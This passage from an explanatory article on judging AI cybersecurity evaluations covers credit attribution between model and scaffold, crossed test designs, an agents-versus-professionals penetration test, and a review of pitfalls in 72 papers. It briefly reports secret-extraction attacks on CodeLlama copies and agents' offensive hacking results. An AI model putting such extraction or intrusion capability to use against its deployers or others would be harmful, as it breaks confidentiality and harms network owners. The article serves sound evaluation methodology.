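| Old model | 10% | 25% |
| New model | 30% | 70% |

If the switch to the new model comes first, the score rises from 10% to 30%, and adding steering then raises it to 70%, so the model contributes 20 points and steering 40. If steering comes first, the score rises from 10% to 25%, and the new model then raises it to 70%, so steering contributes 15 points and the model 45.

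Both calculations are correct. The shares depend on the order because steering helps the new model more than the old one. If the two effects added up, the steered new model would score 10 + 20 + 15 = 45%. The other 25 points come from the combination, which statisticians call an interaction, and each calculation credits them all to whichever change comes last.

Averaging over the two orders gives the model (20 + 45)/2 = 32.5 points and steering (40 + 15)/2 = 27.5, which splits the 25 points equally between them. This average is called a Shapley value, and it works for any number of causes. *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dependence on order in economics and offers a version of this average as a solution.

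The average is a reasonable way to divide credit but a poor guide to some decisions. A company with nobody to steer the model should expect a new model to add 20 points, while a team that already steers its old model should expect 45. Testers should therefore publish all four scores as well as the average.

### Crossed designs in practice

In Tang and colleagues' competition, each of four agents used each of three models to attempt the same 17 hacking challenges. The table shows how many challenges each combination solved.

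| Agent | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| NYU | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Commercial agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |

The weakest combination of model and agent solved one challenge, and the strongest solved 12. Changing the model first, from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5, adds two solutions, and then changing the agent adds nine. In the reverse order, changing the agent adds two and changing the model adds nine. Averaged over both orders, each change accounts for 5.5 of the 11 additional solutions. Tang and colleagues gave the models different budgets to allow for their prices, so the model's share includes any effect of the budget.

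They concluded that the model determines the best result an agent can achieve. Haiku 3.5's results fit this, since it never solved more than three challenges. But Sonnet 4.5 also solved only three with the Cybench agent, so a poor agent can limit a strong model just as much. The better agents let the model install tools and run any command, while the Cybench and NYU agents relied on custom or fixed tools.

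In other cases, weaker models can gain more than stronger ones from a better scaffold. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, a more detailed prompt and a map of the program's function calls raised a severity-weighted score by 86% for the small Gemma-4-31B, 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer-2.5 and 2% for GPT-5.5. The prompt and map probably supplied information that a strong model could work out for itself, whereas a model likely has to be fairly strong to make good use of tools it can choose freely.

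This comparison changed the prompt and the map together, which hid a possible problem with the map. GLM-5.1 found an average of 30.5 flaws with a minimal prompt and 42 with the detailed prompt and map, but 71.5 with the detailed prompt alone. The runs with the detailed prompt alone cost about three times as much as those with the map, so GLM-5.1 may have found more flaws simply because it worked longer. Each figure is the average of only two runs.

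Public leaderboards rarely include enough combinations of model and scaffold to separate their effects. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and attributed 53% of the variation in ability to the model, 38% to the scaffold and 9% to the particular pairing. But 93 of the 111 models had run in only one scaffold, so there was little evidence about how they would have done in another.

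Among the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped, the model's share was 81%, the scaffold's 14% and the pairing's 5%. Even there, the model's share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 93%. The *CyberGym-E2E* scores have the same weakness because each model ran in its own maker's scaffold.

A crossed design also needs enough attempts. With n independent attempts per combination, the standard error of the interaction is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four success rates p. In the invented example, 100 attempts per combination would give 95% confidence intervals of 25 ± 16 points for the interaction and 32.5 ± 8 points for the model's average share. With ten attempts, the margin for the interaction would be 52 points, and the testers could not tell whether the interaction was positive.

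Testers can compare two versions of all five differences by running 2³ = 8 combinations instead of 2⁵ = 32, because only the problem, the system and the steering require new runs. They can grade the same outputs by a lenient rule and a strict one, and if they keep every result, they can calculate how good the system would have looked from its best attempts alone. Someone who has already seen a solution cannot steer a second attempt at the same task fairly, so testers need to assign people to tasks at random and never give anyone the same task twice.

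A fair comparison of agents with people must give both the same target and grade them the same way. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes such a test, in which ten professionals and several agents searched a live university network of about 8,000 machines. A new scaffold called ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid. Existing scaffolds, including OpenAI's Codex, did worse than most of the professionals, so a test without ARTEMIS would have made agents look much weaker.

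The 82% implies nine valid submissions out of 11, which gives a Wilson interval of 52% to 95%. The test used a single network, so it is better evidence that an agent can compete with professionals than of how often an agent would do so.

### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

Fair tests also need careful reporting. *Chasing Shadows*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, examines how often research on language models and security falls into nine common pitfalls. Fifteen researchers reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and every paper had at least one pitfall. Six of the nine pitfalls are relevant to the differences between demonstrations and evaluations.

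| Pitfall | Papers affected | Related difference |
|---|---|---|
| The model may have seen the test data in training | 47 | Easier problems |
| The model cannot read the whole input | 24 | Weaker system |
| The researchers apply findings to models they did not test | 34 | Different system |
| The paper does not identify the exact model | 62 | Unknown system |
| The prompt is unsuitable, or the same for every model | 23 | Too little steering |
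| A language model labels data and nobody checks the labels | 15 | Unreliable grading |

These counts include papers in which a pitfall was only likely or affected only part of the work. For 27 of the 47 papers in the first row, the reviewers had no direct evidence that the model had seen test data but thought it likely. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found, and none discussed the failure to identify the exact model. The nine pitfalls don't include selective reporting, so a paper could avoid them all and still present only its best results.

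*Chasing Shadows* also includes four case studies that measure how much some of these pitfalls can affect results. The first shows why the exact model matters. When three OpenAI models whose names begin with "GPT-4" looked for hateful posts in the same dataset, their accuracy ranged from 77% to 89%, and they caught 41% to 82% of the hateful posts.

The same case study tested whether models would reveal a secret they had been told to keep. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against one copy of CodeLlama and 70% of the time against another. The copies differed in quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory), so a paper that names only "CodeLlama" could be describing either one.

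In the second case study, the researchers trained a small model to detect vulnerable code and deliberately included some of the test data in its training data. Including a fifth of it raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.08 to 0.11. They also checked seven existing models for signs of memorisation by giving them half of a code change's description, or half of a function, from PrimeVul and asking for the rest. None of the models reproduced any of the 100 descriptions or 100 functions.

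The third measured how much code exceeded some models' input limits. About half of the vulnerable functions in three popular datasets were longer than 512 tokens, yet eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection used at least one model that could process no more than that. In the fourth, the researchers repeatedly trained a small coding model on its predecessor's output, and the output became more erratic with each generation.

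*Chasing Shadows* presents these effects as examples, not as estimates for the whole field, and many of the models are small or old. The 512-token limit is no longer a concern for leading agents. Identifying the exact model still matters, as the two versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro show.

### Questions for readers

Each of the five differences suggests questions to ask about a new demonstration:

- Easier problems: What did the system receive besides the program? Had somebody chosen the file or described the flaw, and was the answer already public?
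- Stronger systems: Which model version, scaffold and budget produced the result? Did the evaluation that seems to contradict it use the same ones?
- Expert steering: What did people do before, during and after the run, and could someone without their expertise do the same?
- Selective reporting: How many attempts, targets and reports did the published successes come from, and who chose which to publish?
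- Lenient grading: Who decided that the result was correct, and by what rule? For a reported flaw, VulnCheck, a security company, suggests asking whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, whether somebody had already found the flaw, and whether it falls within what the project tries to protect against. For a patch, did anyone test other ways to trigger the flaw?

### What authors should publish

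- Easier problems: everything the model received, the date on which each flaw became public and, if possible, results on the same flaws with less information.
- Stronger systems: the exact model version and date of use, the quantization if the model is downloadable, the scaffold, the limits on time and spending, and an older model's result with the same set-up.
- Expert steering: the full prompts and logs, every intervention, and the hours that people spent preparing the target, building the scaffold and reading outputs.
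- Selective reporting: the number of targets, attempts and reports, including failures, and how the authors chose their examples. If some flaws are still unpatched, authors can publish the counts immediately and the details later.
- Lenient grading: the grading rule, fixed before the run, and the number of results that reviewers accepted, rejected and did not check. If a language model did the grading, authors should also report how often it agreed with human experts on a random sample.
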